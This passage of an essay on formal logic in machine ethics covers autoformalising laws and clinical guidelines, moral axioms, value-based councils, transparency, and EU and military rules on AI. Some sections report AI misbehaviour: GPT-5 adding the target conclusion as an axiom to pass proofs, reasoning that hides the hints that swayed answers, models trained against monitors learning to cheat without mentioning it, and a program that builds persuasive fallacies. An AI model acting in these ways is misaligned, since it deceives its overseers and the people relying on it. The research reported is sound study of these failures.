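A program can then divide the statements into a group to accept and a group to reject, keeping inconsistent statements in separate groups as much as possible. But the score depends only on how the statements are divided, so it is the same whichever group the program accepts. Huntsman breaks the tie by giving priority to a statement that people already have reason to believe. Checking for coherence can expose a doubtful report, but a story about an attacking F-14 can be perfectly coherent and still be false.

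### From English to formulae

Experts have formalised rules by hand for decades. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) mentions projects to encode the French tax code and Canadian policy proposals, as well as private companies that build similar programs into American tax software. The work is slow because it requires people who understand both the rules and the logic, so researchers now use language models for it.

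Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, divide the job into two tasks. The translator first chooses a vocabulary and then expresses each sentence in it. Take the rule "Do not treat a patient who refuses." The vocabulary might contain the symbols Patient(x), Refuses(x) and Treat(x), and the formula might be:

∀x (Patient(x) ∧ Refuses(x) → O¬Treat(x))

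The formula is a fair translation of the sentence. But the vocabulary has no symbol for competence to refuse, so nobody can use it to write an exception for delirious patients. Brunello and colleagues argue that studies that mix the two tasks are hard to compare. Translating into a ready-made vocabulary is much easier for a model than inventing its own.

### Twenty rules about a white line

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line on roads. The model had to translate each rule into Prolog, a logic programming language. It received sixty ready-made predicates and could add more. The researchers compared three methods and judged by hand whether each translation ran and was faithful to the rule.

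| Method | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Translate a simplified, regimented English version, after seeing 19 examples | 11 |
| Translate the ordinary English, after seeing 19 examples | 12 |
| Identify who may do what, describe the scene, then write the rule, without examples | 15 |

The third method makes the model spell out what a human driver takes for granted, such as that a solid line separates opposing traffic. The evidence that this works better than translating ordinary English directly is weak. It corrected four rules and spoiled one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

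None of the three methods captured the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They all missed the causal connection between the narrow lane and the ban. The model also wrote predicates such as "safe distance" without defining them in metres. This is faithful to the law, which deliberately leaves the distance open, but a car can't apply such a predicate until somebody adds a number.

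### Cancer guidelines

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk et al., 2026) comes closer to life-and-death decisions. NICE publishes clinical guidance for England and Wales. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 translate its guidelines on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programs. The model first listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and finally the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original guideline.

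The translations of the lung cancer guidelines were 54.8 per cent accurate. Asking for all the rules in a single step gave 58.2 per cent accuracy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The translations of the pancreatic guidelines were more accurate, but all the worked examples in the instructions came from those guidelines. The lung result therefore better indicates what a hospital could expect from a document the system hadn't been prepared for.

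Most of the errors were omissions. For instance, the model sometimes dropped the word "urgent", and it never expressed that a scan should come before doctors drain the bile duct. It also produced no rule for some statements that aren't about individual patients, such as one that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain scanner.

The team then ran the pancreatic rules on twenty patient descriptions written by oncologists. About 89 per cent of the program's recommendations matched the clinicians' reading of the guidelines, and it missed about 23 per cent of the recommendations it should have made. Most of these mistakes occurred because the model left out facts about the patient or added wrong ones when it translated the description, and few came from the rules. The descriptions triggered only about 64 per cent of the rules, so the rest were not tested.

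An incomplete record is in one respect more dangerous here than fog was for PERI.2, because a missing fact can complete a proof instead of stopping it. One rule offers a scan to people who have pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. Answer set programming treats whatever the program can't derive as false, so if a doctor forgets to record a patient's jaundice, the program counts the patient as having none and can apply the rule. Gupta and colleagues say their system isn't ready for clinical use and that clinicians would have to distinguish "absent" from "unknown".

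Newer models would probably score higher, but a hospital using a system in which 95 per cent of the rules were correct would still need to know which ones were wrong.

### What the proof checker never sees

A proof checker receives only formulae, not the English sentences they came from, so it cannot check whether the translation is accurate. Each translation below is well-formed, and a checker would accept any valid proof built on it.

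| Original | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left | A lane for straight ahead *and* left | The rule may not cover a lane for only one of the two |
| An *urgent* scan | A scan | The patient may wait for weeks |
| A design *by* Max | A design that Max *adores* | The proof is about different designs |

The first error comes from Zin and colleagues, whose graders marked "and" as wrong. Arguably, a lane with a combined arrow does serve both kinds of traffic, so even choosing such a small word required deciding what the court meant. The missing "urgent" comes from the cancer guidelines.

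The third comes from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), which tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would distort a translation to make a proof succeed. The researchers gave the models 303 reasoning problems in English and asked for proofs in Lean. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, between 87 and 99 per cent of its outputs passed Lean's checks. The researchers found no sign of systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure instead.

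The results were worse when the researchers fixed the translation first and then asked for a proof. GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two stages immediately reveals the added axioms.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation. Its errors were already in that translation, so comparing the stages did not reveal them. The example about Max comes from a run in which the model wrote everything together. It openly reinterpreted "by" in its written reasoning, but a second language model checking for unfaithful translations missed the change.

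### How to catch a bad translation

The most natural test is to translate the formula back into English, without looking at the original sentence, and compare the two. Gupta and colleagues gave their clinicians a plain-English version of every rule for this purpose. *ReviewScore* (2025) applies the test to arguments in scientific peer reviews. A language model translates in both directions and checks whether the sentences match, while a solver checks the logic. The program makes up to ten attempts and, if none succeeds, returns the last one. A hospital should never allow its system to return a failed attempt.

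Back-translation can reveal a missing "urgent" or a misplaced "and", but not that two people understand the same word differently. For example, Refuses(x) translates back to "the patient refuses" whether or not the system counts a shake of the head as a refusal. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) treats back-translation only as a baseline for better methods, and introduces Driftbench, a set of test translations with labelled changes of meaning.

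A counterexample can be easier to judge than a formula. An engineer could use a model finder to search for a situation in which a patient has a suspicious scan but the rules don't require urgent action. A doctor who can't read logic could still see that this patient should be in hospital.

In a related test, Kim and colleagues asked the models to prove each conclusion and, separately, to disprove it. Both attempts can succeed only if the original premises are contradictory or at least one translation is wrong. On FOLIO, a widely used set of logic problems, both succeeded on 7 to 11 of 203 problems, depending on the model and the instructions. In eight problems, the dataset itself was at fault, usually because its premises contradicted each other. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) also argues that flaws in FOLIO and another dataset, MALLS, may have misled researchers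 about how well models translate. When both proofs succeed, a hospital should therefore suspect its own rulebook as well as the translation.

Another option is to translate the text several times and look for disagreements. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for formally verified law, cites work outside law that reached 99 per cent soundness by having language models formalise the same text repeatedly and checking whether the results were logically equivalent. It also cites a study in which GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into code that was grammatically valid 88.8 per cent of the time, but that figure does not measure whether the code preserved the law's meaning.

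Agreement between translators is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. The traffic study allows a rough check, because three methods translated the same twenty rules with the same model. At least two methods were right on fourteen rules, one fewer than the best method got right alone. All three failed on three of the rules. Using different models, or a model and a lawyer, would probably work better.

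Engineers can also run the rules on cases with known answers. *DeonticBench* (2026) does this with thousands of questions about tax, airline and housing rules. A generated program passes if it runs without errors and gives the expected answer, but it can reach that answer for the wrong reason. The known answers may also not be independent. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly compared encoded law with the authorities' own code, a calculator or another encoding, and proposes using records of what actually happened. For a hospital, these would be old cases that a panel of doctors had decided without the program.

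### Who should the car hit?

Suppose that the facts and the translation are both correct. The verdict still depends on the moral axioms, which no sensor can supply.

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, visitors choose whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. Geoff Sutcliffe, who maintains TPTP, a library of problems for testing theorem provers, turned its dilemmas into an exercise for the prover Vampire. TPTP's *The Deathly Dilemma* instructs people to work through the scenarios, make their choices and write down their reasons. They are then told to encode the situation, the number of deaths and their moral principles as axioms, and to use Vampire to work out what the car should do. Finally, they are told to be surprised, adjust their moral axioms and start again.

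Suppose a car's brakes have failed. If it goes straight, it will kill two adults crossing against a red light. If it swerves into a barrier, it will kill its passenger, a child.

| Moral axiom | What follows |
|---|---|
| Kill as few people as possible. | Swerve |
| Save people who obey the law before people who break it. | Go straight on |
| Save children before adults. | Go straight on |
| The first two axioms together, with no ranking | Both, which is a contradiction |

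The exercise also has a numerical version, in which each person gets a score and the car saves the group with the higher total. If the child scores 5 and each of the two adults scores 3, the car saves the adults, 6 to 5. If each adult scores 2 instead, it saves the child, 5 to 4. Changing each adult's score by one point changes who dies, and no experiment can measure whether the right score is 2 or 3.

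A surprising conclusion is useful because it can expose a problem with a principle. Someone may sincerely accept "save people who obey the law" until the prover derives that the car should run over a five-year-old who stepped off the kerb. Philosophers also revise principles that lead to unacceptable verdicts in particular cases. The danger is that people keep adjusting the axioms until Vampire derives the choices they started with. The proof then shows that their choices can be made consistent, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept them.

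### A ranking that never changes

People can't adjust a running system's axioms after every surprise, so designers may give it a fixed way to resolve conflicts between norms. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a runtime for AI agents, the software that keeps an agent working and remembering for weeks. The runtime includes a "normative calculus" inspired by the Stoic ethics of the philosopher Lawrence Becker. The calculus is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result, and it records which axioms led to each safety decision. A language model also scores autonomous output before it leaves the system.

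Brady tested the calculus for completeness, determinism and monotonicity over every combination of propositions it can receive. These tests are worthwhile, but a terrible ranking of norms could pass them. Suppose a designer ranked physical safety below legal and social norms. A care robot that heard a patient fall behind a locked bathroom door would put privacy above the danger, record its exact reasoning, and stay outside every time.

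Reversing the order would bring back forced treatment, because a robot that always put physical safety first would override every refusal. It would also treat a slight risk of a bruise like a probable death. The ranking therefore has to allow exceptions and account for how severe and how likely each harm is, and somebody has to formalise these rules.

Brady calls the calculus a "structured decision procedure, not a proof system" and offers no safety guarantee. His evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days.

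### Assisted suicide in formulae

Wehr, who would make do with first-order logic, devotes a chapter of his thesis to a formal argument that Canada should legalise assisted suicide. Another chapter concerns Sue Rodriguez, a terminally ill woman who asked the Supreme Court of Canada for the right to a doctor's help in dying. She lost by five votes to four in 1993. The following argument is far shorter than a serious formalisation and isn't Wehr's own, but it shows where disagreements can arise:

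1. A competent adult who is dying and suffering unbearably may choose to end his or her life.
2. If someone may make a choice, the law should let a doctor help, unless this would seriously endanger others.
3. With proper safeguards, letting doctors help such patients would not seriously endanger others.
4. So, with proper safeguards, the law should let doctors help such patients.

Someone who believes that life belongs to God will reject the first premise, and no statistics will change that. Someone who fears that relatives will put pressure on disabled people will reject the third premise, which evidence from countries with similar laws could support or undermine. A judge may accept all three and ask what "unbearably" means. Without the numbered premises, these three people could argue without noticing that they disagreed about different things.

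Wehr thinks people can use logic to trace a dispute about a complex question back to its fundamental sources. He counts that as progress, though he doesn't expect logic to make people with conflicting moral beliefs agree. He leaves words vague until a critic says a premise is too vague to judge.

His own experience is some evidence that this works. While formalising an argument against Canada's ban on blood donations from men who have sex with men, he found that he had to assume lifting the ban wouldn't lead many more donors to lie about their risks. He also reports that on every issue he tried, including assisted suicide, the work increased his respect for his opponents. This is one person's testimony, and people who choose to formalise arguments may already be unusually willing to change their minds.

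If a machine had to decide whether to help a patient die, somebody would have to tell it which premises to use, because a clear list of disagreements wouldn't settle the decision. In 2015, the Supreme Court of Canada reversed its 1993 position on assisted dying, partly because the evidence about safeguards had changed. A system given its premises in 1993 would have needed people to notice that change and update the premises.

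### A council in the living room

When people disagree about principles, a system could combine several sets instead of choosing one. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a "moral council" inside the machine, where each stakeholder has a software representative that contributes norms and arguments. If the representatives agree that some available action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise it builds a Dung-style graph of their arguments and looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together.

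In one example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The family's norms imply that the house should alert the parents and not the police. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires otherwise, while the law's representative argues for calling the police. The teenager claims that medical use isn't illegal behaviour, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument.

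Two sets of arguments survive, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the house compares the values they promote, using this order of importance:

legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers, health

Under one rule for comparing sets of values, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, it contains one that is at least as important. The arguments for calling the police promote legality and health. Legality ranks highest, and the arguments against calling promote nothing as important, so the house calls the police. Under another rule, which compares the least important values, the two sets tie because both include health. If privacy ranked above legality, the house would not call under the first rule.

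So the order of values and the rule for comparing sets determine the outcome, and the council chooses neither. Liao and colleagues assume that the order is given. Who sits on the council matters just as much. The teenager has the most to lose but gets only one claim, inside the family's set of norms. In a hospital, relatives, doctors, lawyers and the insurer could all be represented on the council while an unconscious patient is not.

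The council is still better than a single hidden code because the manufacturer has to state its interests as norms that others can attack. Liao and colleagues also want the system to explain why the losing set lost, and they reject a simple majority vote.

### Judging a choice from its possible endings

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, address a different difficulty, the uncertainty about how a machine's action will turn out. They adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The machine lists the possible outcomes of each action, then checks whether the choice would be defensible in retrospect from each outcome, given the information available when the choice was made.

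In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they have nothing, but they can still say that an even chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple, whereas if they take the apple, they have to admit to passing up that chance. Tossing the coin is the better choice because it won't look like a mistake whether they win or lose.

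This doesn't require saying exactly how many apples the holiday is worth. Kolker and colleagues put outcomes into classes, and any benefit in a higher class outweighs every benefit in a lower one. A hospital could rank survival above comfort this way. But it would then need a rule for tiny probabilities, or a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life could justify leaving a patient in agony.

The procedure also works with more than one moral theory. In the earlier example of two ventilator patients, suppose that patient A is already on the machine, and that moving it to patient B would lower A's chance of survival but raise B's by more. If only the expected number of survivors matters, the doctor can defend moving the ventilator even if both patients die, but if she leaves it with A and B dies, she has to explain why she didn't move it.

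If a rule also forbids taking a ventilator away from someone who still benefits from it, every outcome of moving the machine includes a violation, while leaving it in place still means fewer expected survivors. Either choice will be wrong in hindsight under one of the two theories. In such cases Hansson recommends the action that is most acceptable in its most probable outcomes, but someone first has to decide how much a broken rule counts against a lost chance of survival. Kolker and colleagues let designers treat the theories equally or give one priority, and that choice is another moral premise.

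Their program takes the possible outcomes and their probabilities as input, and somebody must already have translated the general rules into statements about the case at hand. A hospital that used it would still have to check whether the estimate of B's chances came from patients like B.

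## What must people be able to see, check and overrule?

Suppose the adjudicator gives the ventilator to patient B, and patient A's daughter asks why. The hospital could print the proof for her. It would contain every premise and every step, but it still might not answer her question, because people who call a system "transparent" can mean any of four things:

1. People can inspect the premises.
2. Somebody can check each step.
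3. A person whom the decision affects can understand the reasons.
4. Somebody can contest the decision, or stop it in time.

| Demand | What a formal proof provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the premises | A list of every premise used | Where each one came from and whether it is true |
| Check the steps | Everything a small trusted checker needs | Nothing, if the checker works |
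| Understand the reasons | A complete record for readers who know the logic | A version that a relative or an officer can follow |
| Contest or stop | A definite premise to object to | Time, authority and an off switch |

A proof fully meets only the demand for checkable steps. It only partly lets people inspect the premises. The daughter could read that B has a 50 per cent chance of survival with the ventilator, but not that the figure came from a study of much younger patients. The hospital can fix this by recording a source, a date and a responsible person for each premise.

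But some premises have to stay secret. The daughter has no right to read B's medical record, and a squad can't show its intelligence to the people inside a building. A court or an inspector could examine such premises on their behalf, but only if the law assigns one of them that job.

### Why should Jones switch doors?

The Rensselaer group also uses the Monty Hall problem, the game-show puzzle that its adjudicator solved, to show why a correct answer isn't enough. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, a contestant called Jones has picked door 1, and Monty has opened door 3 to reveal a donkey. Suppose an AI system tells Jones to switch to door 2 without explaining why. Jones thinks he should stay, as many mathematicians once insisted, and the answer alone gives him no reason to trust the machine over his own judgement. The group concludes that the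 system should supply a verified argument along with the answer.

But it could supply several. One is a calculation. Monty is certain to open door 3 if the money is behind door 2, opens it half the time if the money is behind door 1, and never opens it if the money is there. So the chance that door 2 hides the money is:

(⅓ × 1) ÷ (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½) = ⅔

In another argument, Jones imagines a hundred doors. He picks one, and Monty opens 98 of the others, carefully avoiding the money. Most people can see that the door Monty left closed is a better bet than the one Jones picked. The calculation is easier for a machine to check, but Jones is more likely to be convinced by the hundred doors. A hospital would need both kinds of argument, and somebody would have to make sure that the simple one relied on the same premises as the proof.

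Both arguments depend on the premise that Monty never reveals the money. In the group's version of the puzzle, Monty knows what is behind each door and opening one is part of the game, but readers have to assume that he always avoids the money. If he opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a donkey, the 1 in the calculation would become ½. The answer would also be ½, so Jones would lose nothing by staying. His reasoning may be correct for a slightly different game, but he can discover this only if the explanation includes the premise about Monty.

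### The Lying Machine

Bad arguments can also convince people. Micah Clark, then a doctoral student at Rensselaer, built the Lying Machine, a program designed to produce such arguments. It stores its own beliefs separately from its model of what its audience believes. To persuade people of a claim, it works out what they ought to conclude from their beliefs, and what they will probably conclude given common reasoning mistakes. If those mistakes favour the claim, it builds an argument on them.

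To predict the mistakes, the program uses a theory by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. According to this theory, people reason by picturing a few possibilities, and they keep track of what is true in each one but often neglect what is false. The following puzzle adapts one of his problems about playing cards. A nurse knows that exactly one of these statements about a patient is true:

- He received morphine or adrenaline, or both.
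- He received insulin or adrenaline, or both.
- He received aspirin or penicillin, or both.

He can't have received adrenaline, because the first two statements would then both be true. Yet in the card version of this problem, nearly everyone answers that the equivalent is possible. A machine's output could encourage this mistake by including the argument that the first statement may be the true one and that it allows for adrenaline.

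Clark reported experiments in 2010 and 2011 in which people accepted the machine's fallacious arguments even against valid rebuttals. Showing doctors both sides of a case may therefore not protect them from a faulty argument. But the machine selected fallacies that people are known to fall for, so the result doesn't show how often they would accept an ordinary mistake.

A proof checker would have rejected all these fallacies, which is an advantage of formal logic. But a dishonest designer can still reason validly from a false premise, and the checker's approval may make the conclusion more persuasive. A hospital could mislead patients in this way by truthfully advertising its recommendations as "formally verified".

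### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations should help a doctor notice when a machine is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They made some diagnoses alone and others after seeing an AI model's predictions, some of which were deliberately biased. For example, one model leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

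Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The predictions changed that as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 |
| Ordinary predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations seemed to undo about a fifth of the damage, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even with explanations, the clinicians would have done much better if they had ignored the biased models.

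Reasons in words might work better than a highlighted X-ray, which isn't an argument. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to ignore the advice. No group received the same wrong advice without reasons, so the trial can't show whether the reasons helped or harmed.

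People also defer when the decision is whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers images, then asked them to classify the people shown as enemies or civilians and decide whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially. They weren't military operators and nobody was in danger, so real crews may defer less. But a plausible argument would presumably have been harder to resist than random disagreement.

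*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. People seem to check an AI's answer when checking is easy enough to be worth the effort.

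This suggests that a hospital should not show its doctors the whole proof. The checker has already verified the steps, so rereading them wastes a doctor's time. But she can ask the patient whether he is allergic to penicillin, which the checker can't do. The system could display only the premises whose removal would reverse the verdict and that somebody at the bedside can confirm. Nobody seems to have tested such a display with a logic-based adjudicator, so this is only a reasonable guess.

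### Is the written reason the real one?

All this assumes that the explanation describes what produced the decision. Language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these look much like the arguments the Rensselaer group wants. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), by researchers working with Anthropic, tested whether this reasoning faithfully describes how the models reach their answers.

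Researchers asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't treat length as a sign of care.

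In a hospital, the "hint" could be a remark in the notes that a patient is difficult. Even if that remark changed the model's recommendation, the written reasoning might refer only to blood pressure and age.

Written reasoning can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. It caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions and final output. But when the researchers trained a model not to think openly about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

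Researchers want to preserve "monitorability", which is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability. A hospital that relies on a model's written reasoning therefore can't assume that the next version will be as readable as the one it tested.

In the Rensselaer design, by contrast, every action results from a conclusion that the system has proved through verified inferences, according to *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*. Engineers can apply the test that Chen and colleagues used on language models by changing one input and checking whether the output and the stated reason change together. If they delete the premise that nobody has authorised ending a patient's life support, the robot from the 2006 hospital can no longer derive that ending it is forbidden. A remark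 about a difficult patient can't affect the verdict unless it appears among the premises.

But that holds only from the premises onwards. If a neural network produced the premise "the patient has an infection" from a scan, the proof doesn't show what in the scan led to it. A governor that searches for a justification after a network has made its choice gives no such assurance at all. And if a language model rewrites the proof in plain English for the patient's daughter, it may leave out the premise that mattered most.

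### One verdict, two proofs

A faithful proof can still mislead someone who wants to contest it. Suppose the hospital's rules include both of these principles:

- Give the ventilator to the patient whose survival it improves more.
- Give patients over 75 lower priority.

Patient A is 80 and patient B is 40. A principle about survival and a principle about age are each enough to prove that B should have the ventilator. The program stops at the first proof it finds, which uses the survival principle, and the hospital prints that proof. A's daughter spends an hour finding a doctor who can show that the estimate of her father's chances of survival is wrong. The hospital corrects the estimate and runs the program again, but the verdict is the same because of A's age.

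Everything in the printed proof was true, and it did produce the decision, but she needed to know from the start that a second proof reached the same conclusion, particularly as she might have had a better case against the age rule. The system should therefore remove the principle used in the first proof and search again before it announces a verdict. Two or three further searches would be much better than none, though the system can't always find every alternative. A great many sets of premises may each suffice, and in an undecidable logic the system can't even be sure that none remain.

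She also needs someone she can appeal to. If she objects to the age rule itself, the reasoner can't assess her objection, because it takes that rule as a premise. Only a person or committee with the authority to change the rules can assess it, and they must do so before her father dies.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act treats systems for triaging patients in emergency care as high-risk. A logic-based adjudicator would probably fall under the Act, because the preamble counts systems that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge as AI. The simple lock that prevents a robot from ending life support may fall outside it, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written.

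| Duty for high-risk systems | How a logged proof helps | What the proof can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs of events | It records which premises and rules led to each verdict | Raw sensor data, and searches that found nothing |
| Let the organisation using the system interpret its output | It links every conclusion to its premises | Error rates for the sensors, and the limits of the system |
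| Allow effective human oversight | It gives the overseer specific premises to check | A competent overseer with enough time |
| Let the overseer disregard, override or stop the system | It doesn't help | A working override, and a safe state to stop in |

The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had been taught to be critical and still made mistakes, so awareness alone is probably not enough to prevent them.

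For many high-risk systems, the Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The daughter's printed proof would include more than the main elements, since it contains every step, but it might not be clear and meaningful.

Hospitals must keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Investigating a fatal accident can take longer than six months. Elaine Herzberg died in Tempe in March 2018, and investigators published their final report the following year. A proof takes very little storage, so a hospital could keep one for decades.

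None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the duties may start eight months later for an adjudicator built into a ventilator than for one running on a hospital's computers.

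The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore sets no requirements for the adjudicator that helps a squad decide whether to destroy a building, although that adjudicator's mistakes could kill more people than those of the hospital adjudicator.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *"Autonomy in weapon systems"*. It dates to 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designers to make sure that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. It doesn't set one appropriate level for every weapon. It also doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the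 Rocks points out.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and demonstrated reliability under realistic conditions. A machine-checked proof could contribute to the verification but not to the realistic trials. Under the directive, the interface must be one that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen full of intensional operators would not meet that requirement, even if the logic were sound.

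These rules may not cover an adjudicator that only advises. The directive exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that tells a squad whether a building contains civilians doesn't fire anything. Yet the squad may depend on it completely. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. This would make sense for a system like the Rensselaer adjudicator, because if the person receiving its reports always agrees with them, a wrong report has the same result as a wrong decision.

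The rules are also changing. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgement into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

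A logic-based design could suit annual changes, since engineers can replace one premise without retraining anything. But they would have to rerun the consistency checks each time, and lawyers would have to agree on what "appropriate" means in a formula. The word can probably be formalised only by replacing it with something narrower, such as a rule that an officer of a certain rank must have approved the target within the past hour.

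### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In July 2026, a draft report by a group of government experts included something close to a transparency rule. It required the weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way, according to the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed two further safeguards in the draft, under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and people could deactivate it.

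A formal proof would help with traceability and with explainability to experts. It would do little for predictability, because the effects of an attack depend on what happens after the proof is finished, such as someone walking into the street.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. An automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair describing it a few days later. He said its requirements included control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the report had lost important paragraphs.

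Even the agreed words mean different things to different governments. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" just before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control. He also said nothing in the report should oblige countries to share source code or training data. If other governments take the same view, outsiders may never be able to inspect the premises of a military adjudicator.

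The Red Cross wanted stricter limits than the draft contained. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A building that becomes a target because of how people are using it would be off limits to these weapons, since that use may have ended by the time the weapon strikes. The former hospital in the Rensselaer case is such a building, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it even with a flawless proof that nobody inside was a civilian. A human commander who received the same proof as advice could still order a strike, subject to the ordinary laws of war.

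The review conference ended on 21 November without binding rules, but countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Some delegations had objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision, and both Russia and the United States opposed a binding agreement. As of early December 2026, the talks have therefore produced no treaty that obliges an army to explain an autonomous weapon's decisions to anyone. The existing laws of war still apply, but they don't prescribe how a machine should present its reasons.

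### Twenty seconds to object

A reviewer needs time, whatever the law requires. The formal description of the 2017 trolley case, with one switch and three people in danger, took 39 formulae. An officer who needed five seconds to read and judge each formula would take more than three minutes to review them all, and in twenty seconds would get through four.

Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* (2024) that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that analysts examine targets independently. If the officers' account is right, reviewers could notice when the system had marked a woman by mistake but could rarely tell whether it had marked the wrong man.

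A short review can work when the reviewer has one clear question and can answer it by looking. A nurse can tell within seconds that the patient in front of her is not the man in the photograph, but she can't work out in that time whether a harm is a means or a side effect, or whether an estimate came from comparable patients. If the system needs a human to answer questions like these, the designers have to give the reviewer more time or get the answer beforehand.

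The article in War on the Rocks takes the second approach. It argues that keeping humans "in the loop" suggests continuous supervision, which even conventional weapons don't have, and that what matters is people's judgement before they deploy a weapon. Formal logic suits this view quite well, because a commander and a lawyer can spend a week on the principles and decide which kinds of evidence count as proof that a building is empty. But they can't approve the facts in advance. The radar report that decides the case may arrive ten seconds before the strike, when the person who approved the principles may not be available to check it.

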